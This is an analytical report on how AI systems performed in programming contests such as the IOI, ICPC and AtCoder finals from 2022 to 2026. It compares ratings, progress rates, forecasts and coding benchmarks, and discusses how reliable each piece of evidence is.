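The standings also don't show how much people helped. Someone set up each entry, and an outsider can't tell whether anyone chose between candidate programs, corrected one or suggested an approach. Li, Sun and colleagues describe the solving process as automatic, and nothing in the results contradicts them. But no independent observer was present, and the same doubt made the o1-mini result impossible to confirm in 2024. A declared entry with an observer and a complete log would remove most of this doubt, and organisers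 of some official finals have already let AI systems take part openly. On Codeforces, this would require an exception to the rule or an unrated contest without it.

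## How did AI systems do in major finals?

Since 2024, AI systems have attempted the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the ICPC World Finals and the AtCoder World Tour Finals while people were still competing. In 2024, OpenAI's system finished in the middle of the IOI field. In July 2026, an OpenAI system won both AtCoder finals, and in August NVIDIA's system outscored every IOI contestant. Organisers watched some of these entries more closely than others. Several of the gold medals that laboratories report are for problems their models attempted after the contest.

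### Who competes, and for what

The IOI is an individual contest for school students, with two five-hour sessions on different days and three problems in each. Every problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks that set different limits on the input. A program that is correct but too slow for the largest inputs still earns some of the points. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask, and how quickly they solve a problem doesn't affect their score. About a twelfth of contestants win gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze.

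According to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions took part in 2026, or about four from each. China's four contestants finished 1st, 3rd, 13th and 38th. Its fifth-best student, who could not compete, would probably have beaten most of the field.

In the ICPC World Finals, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every test. As in ICPC-style rounds on Codeforces, the number of solved problems decides the ranking and penalty time breaks ties, but a wrong submission adds 20 penalty minutes instead of Codeforces' 10. Teams qualify through ICPC's local and regional contests. In 2025, students from nearly 3,000 universities entered, 139 teams reached the final, and the top four won gold.

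AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invited 12 people to each of the two divisions of its 2026 finals, based on the previous year's contests. Winning one of those contests earned 100 points towards qualification, second place earned 75 and 30th place earned 1. The algorithm division uses problems with exact answers, like those on Codeforces. The heuristic division has one open-ended problem, and contestants try to get the best result they can without being expected to find a perfect one.

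Finalists have already beaten nearly everyone who tried to qualify, so a percentile among them is much harder to reach than the same percentile on Codeforces. In the 2025 ICPC final, a team needed to solve six of the 12 problems to finish in the middle. An AtCoder final has only 12 human contestants, so a system that came last would have a percentile of 0 and one that beat a single finalist would have a percentile of 8, though either might be better than almost everyone else on the site. Winning a gold medal means beating about 92% of contestants at the IOI but about 97% of teams at the ICPC finals.

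### One set of problems, three scores

OpenAI's o1-ioi attempted the IOI 2024 problems live, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. For every subtask, OpenAI gave the model a version of the problem statement without the other subtasks and had it write 10,000 candidate solutions. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and others to check that the inputs were valid. OpenAI then used these inputs to group and rank the solutions and select among them, as it did on Codeforces.

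The system submitted the best program from the best group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. After solving a subtask, it discarded any candidate for a harder subtask that disagreed with the solution on the easier inputs, because a program for the harder subtask should also be right on those inputs.

With this method, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 and placed in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection step added 57 points. When OpenAI submitted 10,000 programs per problem without selection, the score was 362.14, slightly above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection step gained only 28% of the points that submitting everything gained over random choice.

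The score of 362.14 relied on 10,000 submissions per problem, which no one could make during the contest. At the IOI 2026 limit of one submission per minute, sending that many programs for a single problem would take almost seven days.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, this time with the limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. The method was much simpler. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem from a single prompt with the full problem statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning. This version of o3 was newer than the one in the Codeforces test and had more recent training data, but the data still ended before IOI 2024. OpenAI also searched the training data for the problems.

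Only the score of 213 was earned during the olympiad. OpenAI removed the submission limit for one of the two higher scores and used a better model for the other, so the gaps of roughly 150 and 180 points can't be attributed to live conditions alone. In a retrospective run, developers can also compare several selection methods on the official tests before choosing one, while o1-ioi had a single attempt.

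### OpenAI and Google in 2025

A year later, OpenAI's system finished sixth at the IOI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu said only five of the 330 human participants beat it. This put it in the 98th percentile. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the system specifically for the contest. The IOI field is similar from year to year, so the rise from the 49th percentile is a fair measure of a year's progress, although OpenAI may have used a different amount of computing power.

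The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10. The winning human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025).

Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which worked remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the human teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several agents that each proposed a solution, ran code to test it and then improved on all the agents' attempts. The agents solved eight problems in 45 minutes, by which time the eventual winners had solved four.

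Gemini's total time of 677 minutes would have put it second. The University of Tokyo, which also solved ten problems, needed 1,116 minutes. A commenter in a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings counted 17 submissions from Gemini for its ten solved problems, so at most seven incurred a penalty. Even if the 677 minutes left out those penalties and the late start, Gemini would still be second, with a corrected total of at most 917 minutes.

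Gemini also solved problem C, which only four teams attempted and none solved, in less than half an hour. The task is to send liquid through a network of ducts so that a set of reservoirs fills as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many configurations. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value and used dynamic programming to find the best configuration for any fixed set of priorities. The minimax theorem then turns the original problem into a search for the priorities that restrict the resulting flow the most. The search space is shaped like a bowl, so the program could find its lowest point quickly by repeatedly narrowing the range of each priority value.

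OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, as many as the best human team, and the experimental model solved the remaining one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the first answer was correct for 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions.

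The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's submissions in parallel with the teams'. However, VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* notes that neither company's system technically competed alongside the teams. Contestants on Codeforces were suspicious of the announcements' statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". They also wanted to know what the organisers' oversight had involved and how many solutions the systems had generated.

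According to Lin and Cheng, ICPC confirmed that the solutions from Google's Gemini were complete and accepted, but its review didn't cover the system, the process or the model. The number of solved problems is therefore well established, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of how their systems produced the solutions.

### Gold medals after the contest

Other developers have reported gold medals from retrospective runs on the 2025 problems. The 30-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* scored 439.28 on the IOI 2025 problems, less than one point above the gold threshold of 438.3. Losing almost any subtask would have put it below that threshold.

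NVIDIA later got much higher scores with a method called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem. GenCorrect groups them by similarity and submits one from each of ten groups. The grader returns a score for every subtask, and the model uses these scores and three of its earlier solutions to write better programs in the next round. The five rounds use all 50 submissions allowed per problem.

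*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* gives average IOI 2025 scores for two models, the small Nano-CC and the much larger Ultra-CC.

| Model | One program per problem | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 360.6 | 468.2 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 343.9 | 502.0 |

Ultra-CC gained 158 points between the first and last rounds, although it submitted only 40 more programs per problem. For o1-ioi, by contrast, the difficulty had been picking out the good programs it had already written.

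Feedback helped much less on the ICPC 2025 problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct. Over five rounds, Nano-CC's average rose from 8.6 to 9.4 solved problems and Ultra-CC's from 9.0 to 9.6. NVIDIA counts nine as gold-medal performance because the fourth-placed team, Tsinghua University, solved nine. But 14 teams solved nine, and only Tsinghua, the fastest, won gold, while five of the others won no medal. A system that solves nine problems in a retrospective run would also need a low penalty time to deserve gold.

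Google also reports that, in internal studies, a version of Deep Think similar to the one at Baku reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 ICPC finals. Those problems had been public for at least several months when Google announced the result, so contamination is harder to rule out than at Baku.

### AtCoder's matches between people and AI

In July 2025, AtCoder held an exhibition match between people and an OpenAI model as part of its heuristic final, which OpenAI sponsored. The model worked on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the finalists and led for most of that time. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, overtook it near the end and won. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, OpenAI didn't disclose which model it used.

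GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model, a margin of 9.5%. The margin is hard to interpret because each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula. The ranking is clearer, with the model finishing ahead of 11 of the 12 people, all of whom had qualified through a year of contests.

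Between the 2025 and 2026 finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest live, against 804 people. The agent used models from several companies and found an algorithm that beat the organisers' own solution. Although this contest wasn't a final, the result suggested that Dębiak's win might be hard to repeat.

OpenAI returned in July 2026 and won both divisions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* again describes an exhibition match, with an extra prize of 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the AI and came first. The organisers chose a problem they hoped would suit people. Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and AtCoder based the final ranking on new inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs used during the contest brought no benefit.

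According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The contest ran over two days, and nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00. If OpenAI's system was allowed to keep running overnight, it had ten more hours to work on the problem than a finalist who slept through the break.

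The algorithm final, held the next day, had five problems, A to E, and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists them at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five for the maximum of 8,300. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. None of them solved C or E, so the 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D.

After two hours, the system had made several attempts at the last two problems, D and E, without solving either, though no finalist had solved more than one problem by then. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told livestream viewers that he had expected a perfect score, but that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour.

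Minaiev said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and that a small program around it let the system use more computing power. The system had no internet access. He thought that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

A win over 12 people is only modest evidence on its own, since 13 equally strong contestants would each have a 1 in 13 chance of winning. The margin is much better evidence, because OpenAI's system nearly doubled the best human score and solved two problems that no other contestant did. It had also won the heuristic final the day before.

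### NVIDIA at IOI 2026

At the IOI in Tashkent in August 2026, Xu Qiwen of China had the highest human score, 498.27 out of 600, and the gold threshold was 361.12. NVIDIA's system, based on Ultra-CC, scored 535.4. The researchers believe it is the first AI system to beat the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, so the model couldn't have trained on them. The system followed the contestants' rules on time, internet access and submissions. The researchers say it used the contestants' submission platform, so the score presumably came from the official grader. But they call the run unofficial and unsupervised. The system wasn't a registered contestant, and nobody from the IOI monitored how it produced its answers.

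The team had used IOI 2025 as a practice contest to choose the settings for this run. They chose to store the model's numbers at lower precision, which made it write 3.7 times as fast. On the IOI 2025 problems, this reduced its average score with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%. The team accepted the loss because the extra speed let the system write many more programs before time ran out. Developers who run a model after a contest, with no time limit, don't have to make this trade-off.

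The system wrote 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. It then generated 100 test inputs, ran all the programs on them, and ranked the programs with a scoring script it had written to choose the final ten submissions. At the average length measured on IOI 2025, the 1,800 programs for one problem would amount to about 150 million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips and says the result shouldn't be read as a comparison made with equal resources.

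After the contest, the researchers ran the standard version of GenCorrect on the same problems five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The lowest was slightly below Xu's score, so NVIDIA's system was probably better than the best human contestant on these problems but not certain to win.

These runs also allow a better comparison of live and retrospective results than IOI 2024. The live score was only 14 points above the later average and within the range of the five runs, even though the live system had a larger final round. When the rules and the model stay nearly the same, a retrospective run can estimate a live result well.

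### A November test against a human winner

NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) compared AI models with the human winner of a Codeforces contest. The contest was an ordinary Division 1 round on 21 November 2026, not a final. The models didn't take part live, and the reporters gave them single problems from the round five days later.

Of the 519 contestants, only the winner, Kevin114514, solved problem E2. In the problem, two players try to knock out each other's pieces, larger pieces beat smaller ones, and the program must determine who wins. Kevin114514 solved it almost 110 minutes into the two-hour round. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half.

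Comparing 110 minutes with 12 exaggerates the difference, because Kevin114514 spent most of that time on other problems, while the models worked only on E2. He solved the easier version of the problem after 70 minutes and then needed another 39 for E2.

The reporters also graded the programs themselves instead of submitting them to Codeforces. They used a slow but reliable program to check the answers for 10,000 small cases, with at most four pieces per player. On six large cases, they could check only that the two models' programs gave the same answer. The programs were probably correct, but Codeforces' hidden tests would have been a stricter check.

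The test is even weaker evidence of how the models compare. The reporters had turned off tools for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT and Gemini could run commands. In its first run on E2, Claude returned a request to run a brute-force check of its idea instead of a program. On problem D, which 58 people had solved by the end of the round, all three models returned programs within about nine minutes, and these passed the reporters' checks.

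### The conditions of each entry

The table compares the live entries in the finals. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts above.

| Event and system | Official status | Time | Submissions | Internet | Hardware | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024, OpenAI | – | 10 hours | Up to 50 per problem | – | – | 49th percentile |
| IOI 2025, OpenAI | – | – | – | – | – | 6th, against 330 people |
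| ICPC 2025, Google | Remote, with organisers' guidance | 5 hours, starting 10 minutes late | 17 for the ten solved problems | – | – | Would be 2nd |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | Separate from the teams, with an official judge | 5 hours | 20 in total | None | – | Would be 1st |
| AtCoder heuristic 2025, OpenAI | Exhibition match | 10 hours | – | – | – | 2nd, against 12 people |
| AtCoder heuristic 2026, OpenAI | Exhibition match | Two days | At least 5 minutes apart | – | – | 1st |
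| AtCoder algorithm 2026, OpenAI | Exhibition match | 7 hours | 5-minute penalty for wrong ones | None | – | 1st, against 12 people |
| IOI 2026, NVIDIA | Unofficial and unsupervised | 10 hours | Up to 50 per problem | None | Up to 760 GB300 chips | Above the top human |

There is no known AI result from the 2026 ICPC World Finals.

NVIDIA's entry had the least official supervision, but it is the only one with a published hardware figure. The AtCoder wins are better established as contest results because the organisers announced the matches in advance, ran the contests and gave OpenAI an award for each win. But outsiders don't know how much computing power OpenAI used, so they can't tell what it would cost to repeat the wins.

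## How fast did AI move through the human range by these numbers?

The estimated rating of AI contest systems rose from 1238 for AlphaCode in February 2022 to 2724 for o3 in December 2024, a gain of 1,486 points in 34 months, or about 525 a year. General-purpose language models started later and much lower but reached the same rating, so they improved more than twice as fast. Both rates are based on a few ratings that developers estimated in different ways, and both rates change considerably when the inputs change.

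### From AlphaCode to o3

Under the Elo formula, o3's lead of 1,486 points over AlphaCode means odds of 10^(1486/400), or about 5,200 to 1, that o3 would finish ahead. Nobody has checked the formula over such large gaps, so this is best read as meaning that AlphaCode would practically never finish ahead of o3. Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, a question on a play-money forecasting site, gives the highest human rating at the end of 2024 as 3985. By then, o3 had covered 54% of the distance from AlphaCode's rating to the best human's.

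AlphaCode 2 came in between, in December 2023. Steady progress would have put its rating at about 2200. Chilli's reconstruction gives 1650, and even the most generous reading of Google DeepMind's phrase "just between" Expert and Candidate Master gives only 1900. So progress must have been faster after AlphaCode 2 than before it.

The choice of dates also affects the slopes. The table gives them in rating points per year, dating each system by the last contest in its test, by its announcement, or, for o3, by its public release. Neither AlphaCode system had a public release, so the last row uses their announcement dates.

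| Date used | AlphaCode to o3 | Before and after AlphaCode 2, if rated 1650 | Before and after AlphaCode 2, if rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last test contest | 557 | 275, then 921 | 441, then 706 |
| Announcement | 524 | 225, then 1,074 | 361, then 824 |
| Release of o3 | 469 | 225, then 806 | 361, then 618 |

The announcement date is the least bad choice for dating a rating. A contest date shows how old the problems were, not when a system could first solve them. A release date can come months after the rating. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024) but released it only on 16 April 2025, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. OpenAI had tested an early checkpoint, so the model released in April may not have been the one with the rating.

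The overall slope is between about 470 and 560 points a year in every row. Each 100 points of error in AlphaCode's or o3's rating would change it by about 35 points a year, so even a 300-point error would leave the slope measured by announcement date above 400. In every cell, progress was faster after AlphaCode 2 than before, but the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 4.8, mostly because AlphaCode 2's rating is unknown.

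### The low start of GPT-4

OpenAI first published Codeforces ratings in March 2023, eighteen months before o1. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a rating of 392 and GPT-3.5 a rating of 260, both below the 5th percentile. OpenAI announced o3 21 months later with a rating 2,332 points above GPT-4's, a gain of about 1,330 points a year. Measured to o3's release instead of its announcement, the gain is about 1,120 points a year.

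Comparing the rating of 392 with later ratings requires care because the methods differed. OpenAI used ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. After each simulated contest, it applied the rating update repeatedly, as if the model kept performing the same way, until the rating stopped changing. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the results.

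In roughly half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and got a rating of 0. If that share applies to GPT-4, its average rating in the other half was about 780. Its best rating in a single contest was around 1300. Fitting one rating to all the results would have produced a higher rating than averaging. For example, if a person entered rounds with problems rated 800, 1000, 1400, 1800, 2200 and 2600, and solved one problem in half of the rounds and none in the rest, their estimated rating would be about 690.

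Starting from 690 lowers the slope to about 1,160 points a year. At the other end of the series, o3's rating included about 300 points from a learned ranking that chose its submissions. Removing those points also lowers the slope to about 990. That is still nearly twice the slope from AlphaCode to o3, so method alone does not explain the difference between the two series.

Both series end with o3, so their slopes must differ because of their starting ratings and dates. The GPT-4 series starts 846 points lower and 13 months later than the AlphaCode series. The lower start alone would have raised the slope from about 525 to about 820 points a year, and the later start alone would have raised it to about 850.

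GPT-4 started low because it had neither AlphaCode's contest training nor its huge number of samples. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams used to test it. In December 2023, Google DeepMind argued that generally available systems did so badly in contests because most coding requests tell the model what to do, whereas a contest problem requires working out an approach before writing any code.

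Training models to reason then closed the gap very quickly. After a year and a half, GPT-4o's rating of 808 was 416 points above GPT-4's published rating, but only about 120 above the adjusted one. Reasoning models then added 1,916 points. A yearly rate for this gain is hard to calculate because OpenAI published the ratings of GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 on the same day in September 2024, so the announcement dates give no interval for the 865 points between GPT-4o and o1. The gain from o1 to o3 works out at about 4,200 points a year, but that rate reflects OpenAI's publishing schedule more than the pace of its research.

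### The same climb in percentiles

Measured by percentile, progress appears to have nearly stopped just when the rating was rising fastest. On the list of ratings in *CodeElo*, the 450 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview moved the model past 32% of all users, and the next 415 points, to o1, moved it past another 30%. The 1,051 points from o1 to o3 could move it past only the remaining 7%.

Ranks exaggerate in the other direction. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that o1 had been a "top 1 millionth" competitive programmer and that o3 was the 175th best, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning*. A millionth place makes sense only if the list includes abandoned accounts. Applying OpenAI's percentile for o1-preview to the 89,352 regular contestants whom 123gjweq2 counted gives about 34,000th place. Rising from there to 175th improves the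 rank by a factor of roughly 190, compared with 5,700 when starting from a millionth place.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, described this climb differently in Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*, placing o1-preview around the millionth position and o1 around the thousandth. But o1's published 89th percentile corresponds to about 9,800th place among those regular contestants. Either Weil meant a stronger version of o1 or his figure was wrong by about a factor of ten.

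### From the median entrant to first place

OpenAI's wins at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 came four years and five months after AlphaCode's announcement, and four years and seven months after the contests AlphaCode was tested on. AI systems improved more than "from the middle to the top of a contest" suggests, because the AtCoder finalists were far stronger than the Codeforces entrants AlphaCode faced.

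The IOI provides a second measurement, against a more consistent group of contestants. OpenAI's o1-ioi scored in the middle of that group in 2024, 31 months after DeepMind announced AlphaCode. Two years later, NVIDIA's unofficial entry outscored the best student, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. So AI took longer to get from the median Codeforces entrant (AlphaCode's level) to the median IOI contestant than from there to the top.

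AI also moved quickly through the last part of the human range at AtCoder. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models weren't good enough to compete in the algorithm division in 2025. A year later, OpenAI's system had a perfect score there.

The ratings published up to early 2025 predicted the olympiad result well. When OpenAI announced o3, thezvi's blog reported a median Codeforces rating of 2469 for IOI gold medallists. The model was already 255 points above that, which suggested that a gold medal in live conditions was close. OpenAI's system finished sixth the following summer.

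The date when an AI system would have reached first place, a rating of 3985, depends on which slope one extends from o3 in December 2024. The table shows the date for each slope.

| Slope extended | Points a year | Date of reaching 3985 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode to o3 | 524 | May 2027 |
| AlphaCode 2 (at 1900) to o3 | 824 | July 2026 |
| AlphaCode 2 (at 1650) to o3 | 1,074 | February 2026 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 1,333 | December 2025 |

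GrandCode's disputed first places came in March 2026 and the AtCoder wins in July. Extrapolating from the slope since AlphaCode 2 therefore gave about the right date, while using the average since 2022 gave a date almost a year too late. The timing is partly luck, because a system with the same rating as the best person has only an even chance of finishing ahead of that person. A rating of 3985 therefore wouldn't guarantee winning a final.

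Published Codeforces ratings rose more slowly than the contest wins might suggest. In February 2026, Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 731 points above o3's rating from 14 months earlier, a gain of about 630 points a year. But the two tests had different rules, and ratings that high are imprecise. For the period after o3, live contest results are a better measure of the speed of progress than ratings.

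### How good were the forecasts?

In early 2025, Altman said an internal model already ranked "around 50" and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". Based on the ranks developers have quoted for later models, 50th place would have required a rating of about 3000.

The forecast was wrong on the measure Altman was using. In July 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by GovTech placed models like o3 only in the top 100. After the ICPC World Finals that September, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge suggested that at least a few dozen people were still ahead of the best models on Codeforces. Accrue, which tracks prediction markets, lists a market on whether AI would be first on Codeforces by the end of 2025 as resolved, with the probability at 4%.

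On a looser reading, Altman was right, since OpenAI's system solved more problems than any team at the 2025 ICPC finals. Its first win over human finalists in an announced match came about seven months after his deadline. That is a small error for a forecast of something no system had ever done, and he had appropriately hedged it with "maybe". Weil's error is harder to excuse because he was firmer, calling 2025 the year in which AI becomes better than people "at least by the competitive coding benchmark".

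Bettors on Manifold made the same mistake. In January 2025, they gave a 69% chance that an AI would beat the highest human rating by the end of the year, then 42% later that month. Only 184 units of play money had been bet by then, so a handful of people could have moved the odds. In April, bettors on *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* gave a 69% chance that the best AI rating at the end of 2025 would be 4000 or more. Deep Think's rating of 3455 came six weeks after that deadline and was still 545 points short of 4000.

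The Brier score grades such forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If neither event happened, as the published ratings indicate, a forecast of 69% scores 0.48 and one of 42% scores 0.18. Metaculus forecasters did far better on an easier question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). They gave it a 0.8% chance, and no AI won.

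Metaculus users were too cautious about the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022) lists a median forecast of 28 November 2025 for an IOI gold medal, but the question resolved to 3 February 2025, presumably because OpenAI published o3's retrospective score on the 2024 problems that month. Even if the question had required a live result, which came in the summer of 2025, the median would have been a few months late.

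Another Metaculus question, from 2021, asks when an AI will get more than 80% of contest-level programming problems right at the first attempt. Its median forecast was 2027 as of March 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to 80% in 2026, solving 78.2% of LiveCodeBench Pro with one program per problem. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems are different from Metaculus', but the 2027 forecast looks about right or slightly late.

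### What improved?

Most of the gain came from better models rather than from searching through their outputs. o3's test results imply that submitting one randomly chosen program per problem would match the performance of a person rated about 2110. To reach 1238, AlphaCode needed up to a million programs per problem and a good way of choosing among them.

OpenAI argues that o3 had learned to do some of the checking that people had designed by hand for AlphaCode and o1-ioi. While reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow brute-force program that was easy to get right, then compared its output with that of its faster solution. Careful contestants do the same, and it is impressive that o3 learned to do this in training. But OpenAI overstates the contrast with the earlier systems, since o3's Codeforces rating also relied on many samples and a learned ranking.

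More computing power also explains part of the rise. OpenAI found that o1's performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The 868-point gap between gpt-oss-120b's ratings at low and high effort shows how much thinking longer can add to a modern rating. Some of the climb since GPT-4 therefore comes from using more computation on each problem, and GPT-4 had no comparable way to use it.

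Contests suit this kind of training unusually well, because a program either passes the tests or fails. Altman acknowledged in the same talk that "it doesn't get better at everything". According to The Decoder, he thought the latest model could "program unbelievably well" but was not so good at inventing totally new algorithms. If training helps most where answers are easy to check, contest ratings should rise faster than other measures of programming.

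### Comparison with other programming work

Codeforces ratings rose faster than the other measures, though those rose too. OpenAI also tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, and HackerRank Astra, which uses project-style tasks. The table shows each model's gain over the previous one, in rating points for Codeforces and percentage points for the others.

| Step | Codeforces | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra, first attempt |
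|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 22.8 | – |

On SWE-bench Verified, each gain of 100 rating points came with a gain of about 2 percentage points at every step. This surprisingly steady relationship is the best evidence that contest ratings tracked something useful. The relationship was less consistent on Astra, where o1's gain over o1-preview was less than a third of o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o, although its rating gain was almost as large.

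The contest gain was still larger in absolute terms. A person with GPT-4o's rating would be expected to solve about 6 of the 102 contest problems in o3's test, and o3 solved 73, a rise from 6% to 72%. On the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the rise was from 33% to 72%. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) cites OpenAI's score of 33.2% for GPT-4o on that benchmark. Adding the three gains gives 72.7% for o3, one point more than the 71.7% that the newsletter The Deep View cites as the best result of 2024, so one of the reported gains is probably slightly off.

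Later models may also have improved on SWE-bench partly because they handled tools better, which has little to do with solving contest problems. OpenAI hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it tested that model with Agentless, an outside program that guided the model through each repair.

AI systems were much further behind on paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, a month after OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC finals, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the odds of acceptable work rose about 27-fold in 13 months. The index is a poor test of coding alone because it covers many other kinds of remote work. Still, it shows that AI in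 2025 was far from able to replace most people who work at a computer, despite o3's 99.8%, and that it improved surprisingly fast in 2026.

### Are contest ratings a measure of general coding skill?

There is a serious case that contest results are a meaningful measure of AI coding ability. Li and colleagues point out that solving a contest problem requires understanding a long description, inventing an algorithm and implementing it precisely, often in over a hundred lines. Each contest has new problems and thorough hidden tests, so it is hard to do well by trickery. Li and colleagues call such contests a meaningful benchmark for "many aspects of intelligence". OpenAI concludes from its SWE-bench results that better reasoning carries over to real software, and the steady relationship between contest gains and SWE-bench gains supports this.

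Pan and colleagues write that higher ratings for new models rarely translate directly into benefits for real software development. A contest problem specifies what the program should do, and the judge checks whether it does. Much of a programmer's work is finding out what a customer wants, or changing a large project without breaking it, and contests don't test either.

GPT-4's contest rating, which placed it below 95% of Codeforces users, made it look much less useful than it was. It solved 67% of the short Python tasks in a test called HumanEval and 31 of 41 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Few people would rank a program with those abilities so low at coding. By contrast, o3's rating made it look much more useful than the freelance results would suggest.

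SWE-bench is also an imperfect standard of comparison. Its adoption by the major laboratories doesn't establish that it measures practical ability, though *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* treats that adoption as evidence that it does. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) finds that gains on SWE-bench from additional training don't consistently transfer to other coding tasks, even within the same project. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. If repairing real bugs is too narrow a task to represent general coding skill, contest problems represent it even less well.

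The published results don't show whether contest skill itself helps with other programming, or whether both improved because OpenAI's broader training improved reasoning in general. A SWE-bench score for o1-ioi could have helped separate these explanations, because extra programming training had raised its rating by 134 points over o1's. At 2 percentage points per 100 rating points, o1-ioi should have repaired about 3 percentage points more of the bugs than o1, but OpenAI didn't report its score. Until someone runs that kind of comparison, a higher contest rating is decent evidence that a model from the same family has also become better at ordinary programming, but it doesn't measure how good the model is at that work.
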